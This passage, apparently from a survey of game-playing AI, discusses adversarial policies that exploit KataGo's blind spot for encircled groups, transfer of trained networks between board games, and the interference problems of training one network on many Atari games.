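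Blüml and colleagues did not test MuZero, EfficientZero or any other agent that plans with a learned model. There is reason to expect similar failures, because MuZero's Atari agents also trained on one unchanging game, and their training targets gave them no incentive to ignore a convenient cue. Search would not necessarily help, since a model trained on ordinary Pong would probably predict that the opposing paddle keeps following the ball. This agrees with the finding by He and colleagues that MuZero's model is least accurate for unfamiliar sequences of actions. But the agents Blüml and colleagues tested differed a good deal, and they found that an agent's design affected its robustness more than its learning algorithm did. The size of any drop in MuZero's performance is therefore unknown.

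### An encircling strategy in Go

The most striking failures happened without any change to the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, under the rules KataGo had trained on. The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. During its search, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

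A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary led KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. A simple ban on passing too early stopped it completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the adversary first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then encircles the ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring, but it usually keeps estimating its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

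KataGo measures its search in visits, which roughly correspond to simulations per move. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More search therefore helped KataGo but was not a practical defense, because 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

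The adversary's training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. This is strong evidence that the adversary had found a specific blind spot in KataGo.

People can exploit the same blind spot. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy without computer help. According to the project's page *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would almost never lose with that advantage.

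Without further training, the adversary also sometimes beat two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was a very weak player and its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than those of its new opponents. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero using 800 simulations per move. Neither attack was tried on MuZero, but MuZero learned Go by the same kind of self-play, so it may well have similar weaknesses.

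### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the encircling attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested this repair and two others. In one, they ran nine rounds of training, alternately training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a network design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, which its developer had suggested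 might be why it misjudged large rings.

The table gives the adversaries' win rates. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary published by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
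| KataGo, December 2023 | trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | trained further | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | new version with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder and require more computation, especially when KataGo searched for longer, but none of them removed the weakness. They also failed to prevent a different blunder. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot take one back as planned because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. At 512 visits, the attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version.

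Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that meets only opponents with its own habits may never need to learn to judge these rings. KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a similar explanation in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group in Go is safe if it encloses two secure empty points, called eyes. Players usually recognize a false eye by checking whether the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule of thumb can fail when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups and misjudges them.

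Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for hand-made examples to cover. KataGo switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than its earlier models, but it hasn't announced any new test against encircling attacks. The earlier transformer's result is a reason to doubt that the new design alone will solve the problem.

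### Do people fail in the same way?

One could reply that people also blunder in unfamiliar positions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Wu says that looped groups can fool human players at first. The contest was also unequal, because the adversary could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as its trainers wanted. Nobody can do that with a human champion, but if they could, they might find blind spots that are just as embarrassing. Although KataGo had been in public use since 2019, Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before.

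The reply is right that a single blunder proves little, but amateurs beat the adversary without special preparation, so these positions are not especially hard for people. A person can also often grasp the idea after a few examples, Wu says, and someone who had lost that way several times would at least become suspicious of rings. The bot that lost to Pelrine 14 times could not learn from its losses, because its weights did not change between games.

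That last comparison is partly unfair, since it sets a person who can learn against a network that cannot. Retraining lets the network learn too, and Tseng and colleagues found that it could then defend against any fixed attack with little computation, but had trouble with variations. The nine rounds of the arms race produced rings that differed in size, position and the stones inside them. To a human, these differences are subtle and make the attack little harder to counter. Yet after all nine rounds, a newly trained adversary used another kind of ring to win 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so in this case a longer search made up for most of the weakness that remained after training.

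## Reusing a trained network in another board game

KataGo's developers tried to repair its weakness by training it further on Go. Moving a trained network to a different game is a harder test. If its weights help there, the network has learned something that is not specific to the original game.

### Why a chess network does not fit a Go board

AlphaZero-style programs represent a position as a stack of board-sized grids called channels. In chess, for example, one channel marks the squares with White's pawns and another marks those with White's rooks. For each side, chess needs 8 by 8 channels for six kinds of piece, while Go needs 19 by 19 channels for one kind of stone.

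The outputs differ too. A move in Go is a point on the board, so the network gives a probability for each of the 361 points and one more for passing. A chess move takes a piece from one square to another, and in shogi a player can also drop a captured piece onto the board.

Most networks of this type end in fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. A layer that turns one 19 by 19 grid into Go's 362 probabilities has 361 × 362 = 130,682 weights. The same layer for a 9 by 9 board would have 81 × 82 = 6,642, so the trained weights don't fit even a smaller Go board.

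Matching the shapes would not be enough, because the numbers would still mean different things. If someone padded a chess board to 19 by 19, a channel that used to mark Black's stones might mark Black's bishops. The games also differ in whether their rules depend on position. Silver and colleagues point out that Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board, whereas a chess pawn can move two squares only from its starting rank.

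Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* that self-play training and search are not specific to any game, but that someone usually still has to program each game's rules and set the shapes of the network's inputs and outputs. They used Ludii, a system that then contained more than 500 board games written in one description language. Ludii works out the shapes from the written rules, in the same way for every game.

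### Networks for boards of any size

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) then used Ludii to move trained networks between games. Their networks are fully convolutional, meaning that even the layer that produces move probabilities consists of small filters. A filter is a set of weights covering 3 by 3 squares. The program slides it across the board, so the same weights can detect three stones in a row anywhere on it.

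On a larger board, the network applies each filter at more positions but needs no more weights. The first layer of the Gomoku network has 18 filters, each spanning 3 by 3 positions in nine input channels, which makes 18 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 1,458 weights. The whole network has 180,472 weights on both a 9 by 9 board and a 19 by 19 board.

The value estimate needs an extra step because it is a single number. Global pooling reduces each of the network's internal grids to a summary, such as its average, and the network calculates the value from these summaries. The number of summaries is the same for any board size.

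### Matching pieces and moves

A filter has separate weights for each channel, so the program has to match the channels of the two games before copying the weights. Some matches are easy, such as the channel that shows whose turn it is. Ludii always lists the main board first and the players' captured pieces after it, so the program matches these areas in order.

Pieces are harder to match between games. If each player has only one kind of piece, as in Hex and Go, the program treats the pieces as equivalent. Otherwise it looks for pieces with the same name. If no names match, it compares the pieces' written rules by counting how many edits would turn one set of rules into the other.

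When source channel i matches target channel j, the program copies the weights in every filter k:

target weight (k, j) = source weight (k, i)

If a target channel has no match, its weights start at random values, or at zero if the network will get no further training. The program drops source channels that have no counterpart, and it can copy one source channel to several target channels. It copies the network's middle layers unchanged.

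Move channels also have to be translated between games. Games in which players only place pieces have three: one for passing, one for swapping sides and one for every other move. Games in which pieces move have 51, because Ludii replaces the third channel with 49 that record how far and in which direction a piece goes. When a network is transferred from a placing game to a moving game, the program copies the third channel 49 times. Almost nothing useful about moves carries over from a moving game to a placing game.

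Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) explain in a short summary of the work that people wrote these matching rules by hand, once for the whole of Ludii rather than for each pair of games. The matching does not depend on what the pieces are for, so a stone in Hex and a stone in Go count as the same thing, although players use them for different goals.

### Small boards and large boards

The first experiments used variants of nine games. Most variants differed in board size, and some in board shape or winning condition. Soemers and colleagues trained one network per variant for 20 hours on 8 graphics processors and 80 processor cores. They then tested 150 pairs of source and target variants, counting each direction separately.

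In each combination, the transferred network played against a network trained from scratch on the target game, with both using 800 simulations per move. The first test was 300 games played zero-shot, meaning the transferred network had not trained on the target game. The second test followed fine-tuning, which was another 20 hours of training, this time on the target game. If the transferred network wins about 50% of games after fine-tuning, its earlier training made no difference. A win rate far below 50% indicates negative transfer, meaning the earlier training did harm.

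| Trained on | Moved to | Wins, zero-shot | Wins, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9 by 9 | Hex, 19 by 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19 by 19 | Hex, 9 by 9 | 0% | 48% |
| Konane, 8 by 8 | Konane, 12 by 12 | 100% | 98% |
| Gomoku, 9 by 9 | Gomoku, 19 by 19 | 19% | 78% |
| Breakthrough, 6 by 6 | Breakthrough, 8 by 8 | 0% | 87% |
| Hex, 11 by 11 | Misère Hex, 11 by 11 | 0% | 98% |
| Hex, 19 by 19 | Misère Hex, 11 by 11 | 0% | 3% |

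Networks moved to larger boards did much better than networks moved to smaller ones. Among the combinations that changed only the board's size, 54 moved a network to a larger board, and in 25 of these it won more than half its zero-shot games. None of the 54 networks moved to a smaller board won more than half. After fine-tuning, the networks moved to larger boards won more than half their games in 51 of the 54 cases, though sometimes narrowly.

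Part of the explanation is that the opponents trained on large boards were weak. Games and individual calculations both take longer on a large board, so those networks got through less training in their 20 hours. In Hex, the network trained on the 13 by 13 board won every game against the 19 by 19 network on the 19 by 19 board. But on its own board, it lost every game to the networks trained on 9 by 9 and 11 by 11. Longer training might have reversed some of these results.

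The fine-tuned networks had also trained for 40 hours in total, while their opponents had trained for 20. Both had the same training time on the target game, so the comparison is still a fair test of whether old knowledge helps in a new game. It doesn't show that transfer saves computation overall.

Hex players try to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones, but in Misère Hex whoever completes such a chain loses. The network trained on ordinary 11 by 11 Hex lost all 300 games of Misère Hex that it played without further training. After fine-tuning, it won 98% of its games against the network trained only on Misère Hex. Its filters had probably already learned to recognize chains, so it mainly had to change how it valued them.

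All these players searched with the target game's true rules, which Ludii supplied. A transferred MuZero player would instead search with the model it learned in the source game, which could lead it to choose bad moves.

### From Minishogi to shogi, and from Diagonal Hex to Hex

The second set of experiments transferred networks between games that differ in more than one respect or have different names, in 96 combinations. Most transferred networks won almost no games zero-shot, meaning without further training on the new game.

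The main exception was Minishogi, a small version of shogi on a 5 by 5 board. A network trained on Minishogi won 97% of its games on the full 9 by 9 shogi board without any training there. Much could carry over between these two games. Both have 51 move channels, which matched one to one, and both let players drop captured pieces. Minishogi has 10 kinds of piece per player, counting promoted forms, and shogi has the same ones plus the lance, the knight and their promoted forms. For these four, the program had to use the most similar rules instead.

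The 97% win rate is less impressive than it looks, because the shogi network was a poor opponent. A network trained on Hasami Shogi won 53% of its games against the shogi network, even though Hasami Shogi has one kind of piece and no drops, so a network trained on it is unlikely to have learned much about shogi. Still, the gap between 53% and 97% suggests that training on Minishogi in particular helped.

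After fine-tuning, the Minishogi network's share fell to 87%. It had fewer internal channels than the shogi network, which may have let it train faster in the same 20 hours. When Soemers and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with equally wide networks, the Minishogi network won 65%, which is still a moderate gain.

Transfer from Diagonal Hex to Hex had the opposite result. The two games use the same boards and stones, but in Diagonal Hex a chain counts only if its stones are diagonal neighbours. On a hexagonal board, these are cells that don't touch but have a single edge running between their nearest corners. The channels matched exactly, so the whole network was transferred, including what it had learned about which stones are connected. On a 13 by 13 board, the transferred network won no games of Hex, even after 20 hours of fine-tuning.

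Soemers and colleagues suggest that the two games' ideas of connection may be too different. They also point out that draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, which could make the value estimate inaccurate. These explanations are incomplete, because the Diagonal Hex networks from 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 boards had learned the same kind of connection, yet won at least 99% of their games on the same 13 by 13 Hex board after fine-tuning. Transfer seems to depend on how well training on the first game went, as well as on how similar the games are.

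Results were more consistent in games where players try to complete a line. The fine-tuned networks won more than half their games in 23 of 30 combinations, and at least 43% in the rest. The network from Gomoku won 95% of its games in Connect6, where the line has to be six stones long. But individual figures are unreliable. The network from Squava, another line game, won 94% in Connect6, but only 41% when the researchers repeated the experiment with 18 internal channels instead of 20. Such a small change should hardly matter, so chance differences between training runs are probably large.

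### Programs that receive the rules just before play

General game playing, a much older research programme, tests breadth differently. A program receives the rules of a game it has never seen, written in a logical notation called the Game Description Language, and has to start playing soon afterwards without human help. In the field's international competition, which began in 2005, programs typically get ten minutes to prepare.

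According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020), the first two winners used minimax search with rules of thumb derived from the game description. From 2007, almost every winner used a form of UCT, a type of Monte Carlo tree search that needs no neural network. UCT evaluates a new position by playing random moves until the game ends. It can therefore play any game immediately, but it carries over no knowledge from earlier ones.

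AlphaZero would not have qualified for this competition because it needed a hand-made network for each game and could only play games in which two players with opposite interests and equivalent roles take turns. Goldwaser and Thielscher removed these restrictions in Generalised AlphaZero. It converts a game's written rules into a graph of true-or-false statements, such as whether a square is occupied or a move is legal. The neural network takes these statements as input, and the games tested had between 1,000 and 5,000 of them.

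The program then builds the network automatically. Each layer is half the size of the one before until 50 numbers remain. A separate branch for each player then uses these numbers to estimate that player's moves and expected reward. All layers are fully connected because convolutional filters require information about which squares are neighbours, which the Game Description Language does not state.

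Goldwaser and Thielscher tuned the method on Connect-4 and tested it against UCT in 50-game matches with two seconds per move. In Breakthrough, where players race to get a piece across the board, it won 49 or 50 games after a little over ten hours of training. It also beat UCT in a three-player version of Pac-Man, more convincingly as the ghosts than as Pac-Man. In Babel, where three players build a tower together, it never did better than UCT.

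This made the learning method more general, since it could now set itself up for a new game from the rules alone, but the trained players were as narrow as before. Each began with random weights and took hours to train on a desktop computer, longer than the ten minutes one competition allowed. Goldwaser and Thielscher reply that one competition's time limit should not define the field, and that a system that improves with more time is valuable. That is a reasonable defense of the learning method. The time limit matters more when judging the trained player, because a program that had already learned something useful about games should need less preparation.

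Transfer is an obvious way to shorten that preparation, and researchers tried it in general game playing long before AlphaZero. Banerjee, Kuhlmann and Stone, in *Value Function Transfer for General Game Playing*, combined knowledge from other games with a smaller version of the target game. McEwan and Thielscher, in *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, applied transfer to Generalised AlphaZero in more than 60 experiments on variants of Connect-4, Breakthrough and the simple game Nim. Earlier training significantly reduced the time needed to learn a variant, and it worked best when the source network had learned from several expert networks instead of one.

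Other researchers have extended the method. Partridge and Thielscher adapted it to games in which players cannot see everything, in *Hidden Information General Game Playing with Deep Learning and Search*. Maras, Kępa and colleagues (2023) focused on training a player more quickly and extracting less information from the rules, in *Fast and Knowledge-Free Deep Learning for General Game Playing (Student Abstract)*. *Ludax* (2025) introduced a language for describing board games that runs on graphics processors, which should make self-play faster. Researchers have also begun using language models to write a game's rules as code.

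### Where the translation comes from

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, the journal version of the Ludii study, that a common rule language contains information about a new task that could make zero-shot transfer achievable. Their method uses only a little of this information, mainly the names and movement rules of pieces. Even the names may not match between games, since Ludii doesn't require the people who write them to call the same piece a rook in both.

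*Distance-Based Mapping for General Game Playing* (2021) argues that a program that has already learned many games should be able to gain an advantage in a similar one. The program first has to work out which parts of the two games correspond, and written rules give it something to compare. MuZero has no written rules, so someone would have to tell it which inputs and moves correspond to move a trained player from Minishogi to shogi.

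Needing a translation between games does not by itself rule out general competence, since people get this kind of help too. A chess player who takes up shogi usually learns from someone else that the king is again the piece to protect. The player can then use that explanation to work out what else carries over and what has changed. In the Ludii experiments, by contrast, the researchers' code matched the two games and rearranged the weights before the network received its first position from the new game.

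## One network trained on many games at once

In the Ludii experiments, each network learned one game and then moved to another. Researchers can also train a single network on many games from the start. If this works as well as separate training, MuZero's sixty networks were a convenience, and one network could have learned every game. If it works badly, the games interfere with one another, and separate training hid a limit on what one network can learn.

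### Networks trained on recorded play

Two systems from 2022 showed that one network can at least store the skills for many games. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Zolna and colleagues) introduced Gato, and *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues) introduced an Atari player. Both systems learned from recordings of play by other agents, which had each specialized in a single task.

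The specialists therefore had to learn first, each with its own network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-World Models* that methods which learn from fixed records of expert play cannot improve by playing. Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer do not show whether one network could have learned all the games by trial and error, as each MuZero player learned its single game.

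### UniZero on eight games

*UniZero* (2024) redesigned MuZero partly with this in mind. MuZero's dynamics function starts from one encoded position and works forward by feeding its own output back in. UniZero uses a transformer that receives the hidden states and actions of several recent steps and can refer to any of them. It predicts the next hidden state, the reward, the policy and the value from this history. The tree search then uses these predictions much as it does in MuZero.

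For joint training, the researchers gave every game the same image size and the same 18 joystick actions. All games shared the image encoder and the transformer, but each had its own output heads, the final layers that turn the transformer's result into predictions. For each update of the shared weights, the program drew 32 samples from each game's records and averaged the losses across games.

The table gives the scores on eight games after 400,000 steps. The MuZero in the comparison includes EfficientZero's extra training target for hidden states.

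| Game | Human tester | Eight separate UniZero networks | One UniZero network | One MuZero network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 7,128 | 580 | 1,003 | 590 |
| Boxing | 12 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Chopper Command | 7,388 | 2,802 | 3,501 | 1,989 |
| Hero | 30,826 | 2,991 | 3,003 | 1,999 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 1,012 | 989 | 999 |
| Pong | 15 | 18 | 19 | −1 |
| Road Runner | 7,845 | 5,503 | 6,300 | 5,803 |
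| Seaquest | 42,055 | 750 | 713 | 600 |

The joint UniZero network did better than the separate ones in six games, though only slightly in Hero and Pong. It beat the joint MuZero network in seven.

*UniZero* reports a mean human-normalized score of 46% and a median of 41% for the joint network, against 32% and 17% for the separate networks. However, the scores in the paper's table give the joint network a mean of 38% and a median of 26%. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for the other two agents. The joint network is still ahead on the corrected figures, but by less.

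The joint network's size may account for some of that lead. Its transformer had 12 layers, while the separate networks' transformers had 2. When the researchers compared joint networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers, the larger ones learned faster. The best sign of transfer is in Alien, where the score rose by almost three-quarters. Alien is a maze game like Ms. Pac-Man, and the researchers attribute the wider spread of the network's hidden states for Alien than for other games to this similarity. Retraining the network without Ms. Pac-Man would test that explanation.

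### When one game's training harms another's

A year later, *One Model for All Tasks*, by a team that included some of the same researchers, reported a failure on the same eight games. UniZero's joint network learned Pong quickly and kept playing it well. In Seaquest and Chopper Command, it improved at first, but its scores collapsed later in training.

One cause they propose is interference, the loss of performance on one task caused by training the same weights on another. It arises from the way training combines gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and training moves every weight in the opposite direction. With several games, the program adds their gradients together and makes one update. Suppose that two shared weights have these gradients, with figures invented for illustration:

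Pong: (4, 0)

Seaquest: (−1, 1)

Sum: (3, 1)

With a step size of 0.01, the first weight falls by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. For a step this small, we can estimate the change in each game's loss by multiplying its own gradient by these changes:

Pong: 4 × (−0.03) + 0 × (−0.01) = −0.12

Seaquest: (−1) × (−0.03) + 1 × (−0.01) = +0.02

Pong improves while Seaquest gets worse. If the program had trained on Seaquest alone, the Seaquest loss would have fallen by 0.02.

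The researchers measure such conflicts by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. Here the cosine is −4 ÷ (4 × 1.41) = −0.71. A negative cosine means that an update for either game alone would worsen performance on the other. The gradients' lengths also affect which game a combined update harms, and Pong's gradient is almost three times as long as the other game's. The researchers suggest that easy games can overwhelm difficult ones in this way.

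One remedy is a method called PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other and then adds them. In the example, Pong's gradient becomes (2, 2) and Seaquest's becomes (0, 1), so the sum is (2, 3). A step of the same size now lowers Pong's loss by 0.08 and Seaquest's by 0.01. But the UniZero researchers found that PCGrad and a similar method barely improved their results. The later team tried a third method, which made each training step about 40% slower and helped in only some games.

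### Neurons that stop learning

Conflicting gradients could explain why a network learns Seaquest slowly, but they explain less clearly why it would lose what it has already learned. *One Model for All Tasks* links the collapse to a loss of plasticity, meaning the network becomes less able to learn from new data.

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Many common functions output almost zero when the sum is clearly negative. If training pushes a neuron's sum far below zero for every input, the neuron becomes what researchers call dormant. It then hardly affects the loss, so its gradient almost vanishes and its weights stop changing.

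The share of dormant neurons in UniZero's transformer jumped as the scores collapsed. The numbers in its hidden states also grew out of control, and its internal representations became less varied. The team measured this variety by the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Each pₖ is the share of the network's activity that lies along one independent direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and the network has little left to tell different situations apart with.

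The team proposes that conflicting gradients cancel out, the network's features become fewer and more alike, and neurons become dormant because they can't adapt. The measurements fit this explanation, but they mainly show that these changes happened together.

*UniZero* may have reported no such collapse because its original design used SimNorm, which keeps the total size of a hidden state fixed. In the later tests, SimNorm prevented the collapse but limited the final scores. The network that collapsed probably ran without SimNorm, because its hidden states grew in a way that SimNorm would have prevented. However, the team's summary lists SimNorm as part of the UniZero baseline.

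### Sending games to different experts

The same team tried several changes to UniZero, including an input that identified the current game. This input sped up early learning in easy games but did little for difficult ones. Adding a mixture of experts helped most, and the team named the resulting agent ScaleZero.

In an ordinary transformer, every input passes through the same layers. ScaleZero replaces one part of each transformer block with nine small networks, called experts. One shared expert processes every input. A router, trained with the rest of the network, scores the other eight and sends each input to the one with the highest score.

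If the router sends Pong to one expert and Seaquest to another, the two games no longer change the same expert weights. In the example above, Pong's gradient becomes (4, 0, 0, 0) and Seaquest's becomes (0, 0, −1, 1), where the first two numbers are for Pong's expert and the last two are for Seaquest's. The cosine between them is now zero. The same step size lowers Pong's loss by 0.16 and Seaquest's by 0.02, as if each game had trained alone.

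At the start of training, the router has not learned to separate the games. If it assigned each of eight games to one of eight experts at random, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least two games shared an expert. With 26 games and only eight routed experts, some games have to share. The mixture therefore helps only if the router learns to send conflicting games to different experts.

In tests on the eight games, the router concentrated each game on fewer experts as training went on, and the eight routed experts then had almost no conflicting gradients. The games still interfered with one another where they shared weights. Most of the remaining conflict was in the shared expert, and the mixture did not noticeably reduce conflict at the output of the image encoder, which all games also share.

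### The results on 26 games

The team then trained one ScaleZero network on all 26 games of Atari 100k. The comparison used human-normalized scores:

| Trained players | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 26 separate UniZero networks | 38% | 21% |
| One UniZero network | 31% | 16% |
| One ScaleZero network | 39% | 16% |

Joint training lowered UniZero's mean and median scores. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 claim that a single UniZero network performed comparably to separate ones on the full set of games. ScaleZero reversed the drop in the mean but not in the median.

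*One Model for All Tasks* concludes from the higher mean that ScaleZero achieved positive transfer between games. The evidence for this is weak because the advantage is only one percentage point. The score reported for the separate UniZero networks differs by the same amount between this paper and the 2024 paper, where it was 39%.

The comparison also changes both the training and the network design. ScaleZero trains on all the games together, but it also has a different image encoder, twice as many transformer blocks and a mixture of experts. Isolating the effect of joint training would require ScaleZero networks trained separately on each game, and the published comparison includes none. ScaleZero might owe its mean score to a better design that compensates for the harm done by joint training.

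The researchers attribute the lower median to a few games that are unusual or hard to explore, such as Private Eye. But the separate UniZero networks in the 2024 paper already scored below 1% in Private Eye, so a worse result there could not lower the median, which depends on the middle of the ranking. The score must have fallen in at least one game in the middle or upper part of the ranking.

The researchers also favor different averages on different benchmarks. On 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, ScaleZero had a slightly lower mean than separate networks but a slightly higher median, and the researchers call the median particularly informative for judging a generalist agent. On Atari, the separate networks had the higher median.

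### Matching weak specialists

The 26 specialists averaged 38%, far below the human tester, and EfficientZero's separate networks had averaged 190% on the same games four years earlier. ScaleZero has therefore shown that one network can roughly match a set of mediocre ones. Interference could be worse, or easier to avoid, if the network had to play every game at an expert level.

Training time is part of the reason for the low scores. The ScaleZero paper gives the training length as 400,000 steps in one place and 100,000 to 300,000 in another. Even 400,000 steps in each game would be 1.6 million frames, less than a ten-thousandth of the 20 billion that MuZero's main runs used per game. The paper also mentions a 2019 version of IMPALA that trained one network on many games by playing them but typically needed over 200 million frames.

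Joint training reduced the total number of weights but took more computation. The ScaleZero network has 366 million weights, while 26 separate UniZero networks have more than 1.1 billion in total. But training ScaleZero took about six days on eight graphics processors, or 48 processor-days, while one processor could train all 26 separate networks in about eight days. MuZero's designers would therefore have had a practical reason to train a separate network for each game even if interference had not been a problem.

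The title *One Model for All Tasks* also overstates what the experiments show. The team trained one network for Atari, another for the control tasks and a third for four text adventures, in which the player types commands. The third network matched separate networks in three adventures and did slightly worse in the fourth. The team plans to train a single network on all 48 tasks but has not yet done so.

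For the control tasks, the researchers also tested a method to protect old skills while the network learns new ones. They first trained the whole network on all tasks, then froze its weights and added small sets of new weights in stages. They stopped training on a task once the network had mastered it. The method matched the separate networks with 28.5% less interaction than standard ScaleZero needed. It is unknown whether it would help on Atari, where the games differ more.

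### Two newer approaches

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a much higher mean score for a single network on the 26 games, 110.4%. Separate networks for each game, trained with an earlier method called STORM, had a mean of 114.2%, and the single network had half as many weights. Most of the gap between this agent and ScaleZero comes from the underlying methods, since STORM's specialists were already far stronger than UniZero's. The comparison with STORM is more useful, and it suggests that joint training reduced the mean only slightly.

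The agent trains its policy on play simulated by a learned model and doesn't use MuZero's tree search. When the researchers trained STORM's ordinary transformer on all the games, the simulated scenes became less accurate and the model confused one game with another, so an agent trained on those scenes would learn the wrong behaviour.

They solved this by dividing the network further than ScaleZero does. During a warm-up phase, the program groups games whose gradients point in similar directions. Each group then gets its own image encoder, reward predictor and value network. A router chooses transformer experts using a learned label for each game, so at any point in training, all of a game's inputs go to the same experts. An additional loss trains the network to identify the game from its hidden state. A final transformer, shared by all games, combines the experts' outputs.

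An alternative to further division is to share the same weights across all tasks. Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent called MR.Q on many tasks at once, mostly continuous control but also some games, and gave the network a written instruction identifying each task. MR.Q learns to predict the next hidden state, the reward and whether the episode will end, but it uses these predictions only to train its encoder, never to look ahead.

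MR.Q matched or beat Newt, an agent that plans with a learned model, in all ten groups of tasks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit usually credited to planning comes from the representations a network forms when it learns to predict. Similarly, He and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model mainly helps the network estimate policies and values.

Newt may have been a weak baseline at this stage of training. The main comparison stopped after 10 million steps, whereas earlier work had typically trained for 100 million. A simpler agent without an encoder also matched or beat Newt in all four groups where the researchers tried it. MR.Q kept its lead when they extended training to 50 million steps. However, they describe interference and the loss of plasticity as obstacles to training one agent on more varied tasks.

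### One competence or several under one roof?

If a network gave each of 26 games its own encoder, experts and output heads, it would be 26 specialists with their weights stored in one file. Training on one game could not interfere with another, but nothing the network learned in one game could help it in another.

ScaleZero lies between this extreme and a fully shared network. All Atari games use its image encoder, the shared expert and the parts of the transformer that connect different time steps. The games are divided among the eight routed experts, and each game has its own output heads. At each step, ScaleZero uses roughly 86 million of its 366 million weights.

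A network with specialized parts could still have a single, broader competence. A router could in principle handle a new game by combining experts it had never used together, such as one that had learned about mazes and one that had learned about shooting. The researchers suggest that ScaleZero transfers general knowledge, such as how objects move, from simple games to complex ones. But they did not identify this knowledge inside the network, and their own measurements show that the router came to use fewer experts for each game.

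Two experiments would help settle this. Researchers could leave one game out of joint training and see whether scores in similar games fall, which would show that the network had used what it learned from the omitted game. They could also test the trained network on a game it had never played. The published scores for the joint UniZero and ScaleZero networks, and for the one built by Zhang and colleagues, all come from games those networks trained on.

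ScaleZero would not be ready for the second experiment. Its encoder could process the screen of a twenty-seventh Atari game, and its router would send the result to some of the experts. But the network would have no output heads for that game, so someone would have to reuse another game's heads or train new ones before the network could choose a move.

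## Agents trained to adapt to new tasks without retraining

An agent trained in XLand, a simulated 3D environment that DeepMind introduced in 2021, can attempt a new XLand task immediately because every task has the same first-person view and controls. ScaleZero, by contrast, would be unable to play a new game because it would lack the necessary output heads.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the first agents trained in XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D world. DeepMind's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), describes the work as an attempt to overcome AlphaZero's need to train from scratch for every game. In 2023, DeepMind followed it with AdA (Adaptive Agent), which gets better at an unfamiliar task over several attempts while its weights stay the same.

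### How XLand generates tasks

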